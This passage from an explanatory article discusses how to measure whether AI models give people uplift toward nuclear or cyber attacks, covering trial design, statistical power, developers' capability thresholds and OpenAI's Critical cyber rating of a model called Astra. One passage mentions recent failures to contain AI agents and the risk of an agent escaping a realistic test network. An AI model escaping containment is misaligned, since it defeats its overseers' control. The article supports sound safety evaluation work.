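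Other choices, such as using a target that nobody defends, make a model look more dangerous than it is. Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. A test can easily have both problems, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Evaluators should report how the result changes depending on whether operators watch the screens and whether the model gets one attempt or several.

### Deciding in advance what would matter

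Before anyone takes part, the evaluators need to say what result would change a decision. For the barrier being tested, they might treat a rise of 15 percentage points in the success rate as a reason to limit access to the model. The result would be reassuring only if the whole range of plausible effects was below 15 points. A result that met neither condition would be inconclusive.

With 80 people in each group, the invented 10-point gain from a chatbot on the isolated barrier has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 19 points. The gain is statistically significant, but the evaluators still couldn't make the decision because the true gain could be above or below 15 points. The 5-point gain from agency is even less certain, with an interval from a 9-point loss to a 19-point gain.

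Vaccaro and colleagues favour this use of ranges over a claim of "no significant difference". They also think safety researchers should worry more about missing a dangerous effect than about raising a false alarm. They recommend a test with a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold increase in performance.

Such a test is feasible. If 5 per cent of people succeed without AI, detecting a rise to 25 per cent takes about 80 people per group, and detecting a rise to 10 per cent takes about 720. The smaller rise might also matter for an attack that could cause a nuclear crisis, but researchers would struggle to recruit the nearly 3,000 suitable people needed for four groups.

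The proposed measure of uplift is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. This ratio makes different tests easier to compare, but it depends on what researchers count. If people answer 90 per cent of questions correctly without a model and 99 per cent with one, the ratio of correct answers is only 1.1, even though they make a tenth as many mistakes.

If nobody succeeds without AI, any success with it makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people a completely new ability. In a small test it could also be luck, because when none of 20 people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

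### What earlier experiments lacked

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine public evaluations of people using language models for harmful tasks and found small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods. Eight of the evaluations concerned biological, chemical or more general CBRN risks, and one concerned cybersecurity. None was specifically about nuclear weapons.

Four of the nine studies didn't state how many people took part. Among those that did, the biological and CBRN studies had between 4 teams and 25 people in each group, and the cybersecurity study had 62 volunteers, all employees of the developer. Data is available for only one study, by OpenAI.

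The ratios varied accordingly, from 0.94, meaning that people did slightly worse with a model, to 2.5. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 for drafting a plan to acquire biological weapons. A later Anthropic report gave a ratio of 1.5, which was not significant, for the same model on the same kind of task. A regulator with a threshold of 2 would have reached opposite conclusions from the two trials.

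The complaint about sample size is less true than it was in January 2026, because RAND, Hong and colleagues, and Gupta and colleagues have since published larger trials.

Big trials are slow, so Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest using trials of older models to fit a formula that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. For cyberattacks, they would combine general coding scores with scores on security tasks, which might eventually show how much coding ability matters. There are still too few comparable trials to fit such a formula, and one based on trials of chatbots might fail for agents.

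### When the real system is secret

A public test can't use real nuclear command software, so it needs a stand-in such as the flood barrier. CSIS argues that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce classified networks, and that testers shouldn't try to make them do so after recent failures to contain AI agents. An exact copy would be dangerous if an agent escaped or a description of what it had found leaked.

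Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring how similar a safe task is to a dangerous one on 18 features, such as complexity, the knowledge required and the need for materials. Researchers would then check whether uplift on similar safe tasks predicts uplift on dangerous ones. In a biological example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88 per cent chance that the safe task is a valid stand-in.

The values in that example are illustrative. They would give a safe task with no similarity a 68 per cent chance of being valid, which is odd. Better values could come only from real data, which only a government could collect for nuclear command systems.

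A government laboratory could run both a public exercise and a secret one, then publish how well the public results predicted the secret ones without describing the secret system. This would be far more useful than publishing nothing, but outsiders still couldn't check that the secret exercise was realistic, that the testers had elicited the model's abilities well, or that officials had reported any unwelcome results. The same problem affects the US government's nuclear tests of Claude, whose findings remain secret.

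Restricted registration would help a little. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to keep secure records of test plans and have independent experts review the plans before any data is collected. Reviewers with security clearance could then confirm that nobody had changed the threshold after seeing the results. The public would have to trust the reviewers, but it wouldn't have to rely only on the company selling the model or the agency running the test.

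### What developers' thresholds count

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said a model needs stronger safeguards. The three leading developers set different thresholds, most of which don't address whether a model would help someone seize a nuclear weapon.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. The framework's cyber thresholds mainly concern automation, but the company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* also counts "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" as a cyber risk. That could include a chatbot helping a person.

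OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no threshold for nuclear weapons. OpenAI moved them to a research category, arguing that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting and that material and equipment are serious obstacles. OpenAI's description of the risk includes faster "access to a nuclear threat", so the description could cover theft as well as construction. If OpenAI found that a model had this ability, it would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

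Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, sets thresholds for AI systems that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out serious sabotage, or automate research. It sets no specific threshold for nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. Automated weapons research could in principle fall under the research threshold, but Anthropic's tests for that threshold currently cover only AI research.

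METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes an Anthropic threshold, since changed, for significantly helping people with basic technical training to create or obtain CBRN weapons, including nuclear ones. The word "obtain" made it one of the few thresholds that directly addressed stealing a weapon.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still includes nuclear weapons. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, lists the framework's misuse categories as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to METR, the previous version set the CBRN threshold at helping actors with low or medium resources cause additional severe harm.

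| Developer | Counts help to a person? | Counts autonomous action? | Threshold for nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for biological and chemical weapons | Yes, especially in cyberattacks | No, a research category |
| Anthropic | Yes, for chemical and biological weapons | Yes, for sabotage and research | No specific one |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, for CBRN threats | Yes, for AI research and misaligned systems | Yes, within CBRN |

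A threshold based on automation can miss the risk from a model without agency. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had, making it the first model it had rated Critical in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

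- It can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" without human intervention, in many well-protected critical systems in the real world.
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a general goal.

A zero-day exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The 2025 framework applied the first condition to a "tool-augmented model". The September wording omits this phrase, but OpenAI says Astra has the ability "with the right tools and access".

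Both conditions therefore describe an agent. A model that only answers can't execute anything, so it can't meet the second condition. If a person copied its code back and forth, that would be the human intervention that the first condition excludes. The rating still matters for chat, because the same model can explain a flaw or write a program there, but it doesn't measure how much that would help a novice.

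OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and on work with experts. In a test built from 20 recently disclosed flaws, Astra found and used two others that were previously unknown. It also built working exploits against a hardened browser and operating system. These results come from a special-access version that ordinary customers don't have.

The announcement doesn't compare people who have Astra with people who don't. It also doesn't mention nuclear systems, although the 2025 framework lists hacking military or industrial systems as a possible consequence of Critical ability.

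That framework called for halting further development until OpenAI specified suitable safeguards. The company delayed parts of Astra's training and release, then decided that its strengthened safeguards reduced the risk enough. At first, it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

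### Limiting access before anyone has measured uplift

The main argument for acting early is that models improve faster than researchers can run trials. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach the High level. If a company had waited for a full trial of GPT-5, the model would have been out of date by the time the results arrived.

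Early limits on access also give defenders time to fix flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026, OpenAI released this more specialised model only to vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun releasing fixes. If everyone had received the model at once, attackers could have looked for the same flaws before Mozilla fixed them.

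Critics of thresholds based on ability alone can argue that a skill isn't a risk until it removes an obstacle for somebody, which is how CSIS defines a dangerous capability. The skill may not help an expert who already has it or a novice who can't use it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that a company can withdraw a model it hosts, and that small-scale misuse will probably appear before large-scale misuse. Limits also have a drawback, since OpenAI admits that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate security work.

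The case for early limits is stronger for ordinary cyberattacks. The flaws Astra found were in real software, and a company can relax its limits if a later trial shows little uplift, but it can't undo an attack. Waiting for small-scale misuse to give a warning also doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

The critics have a better case on nuclear weapons. A Critical cyber rating is a good reason to test isolated warning systems more carefully, using an exercise like the flood-barrier one, but it isn't evidence that a person with a chatbot could get past guards or obtain launch codes.
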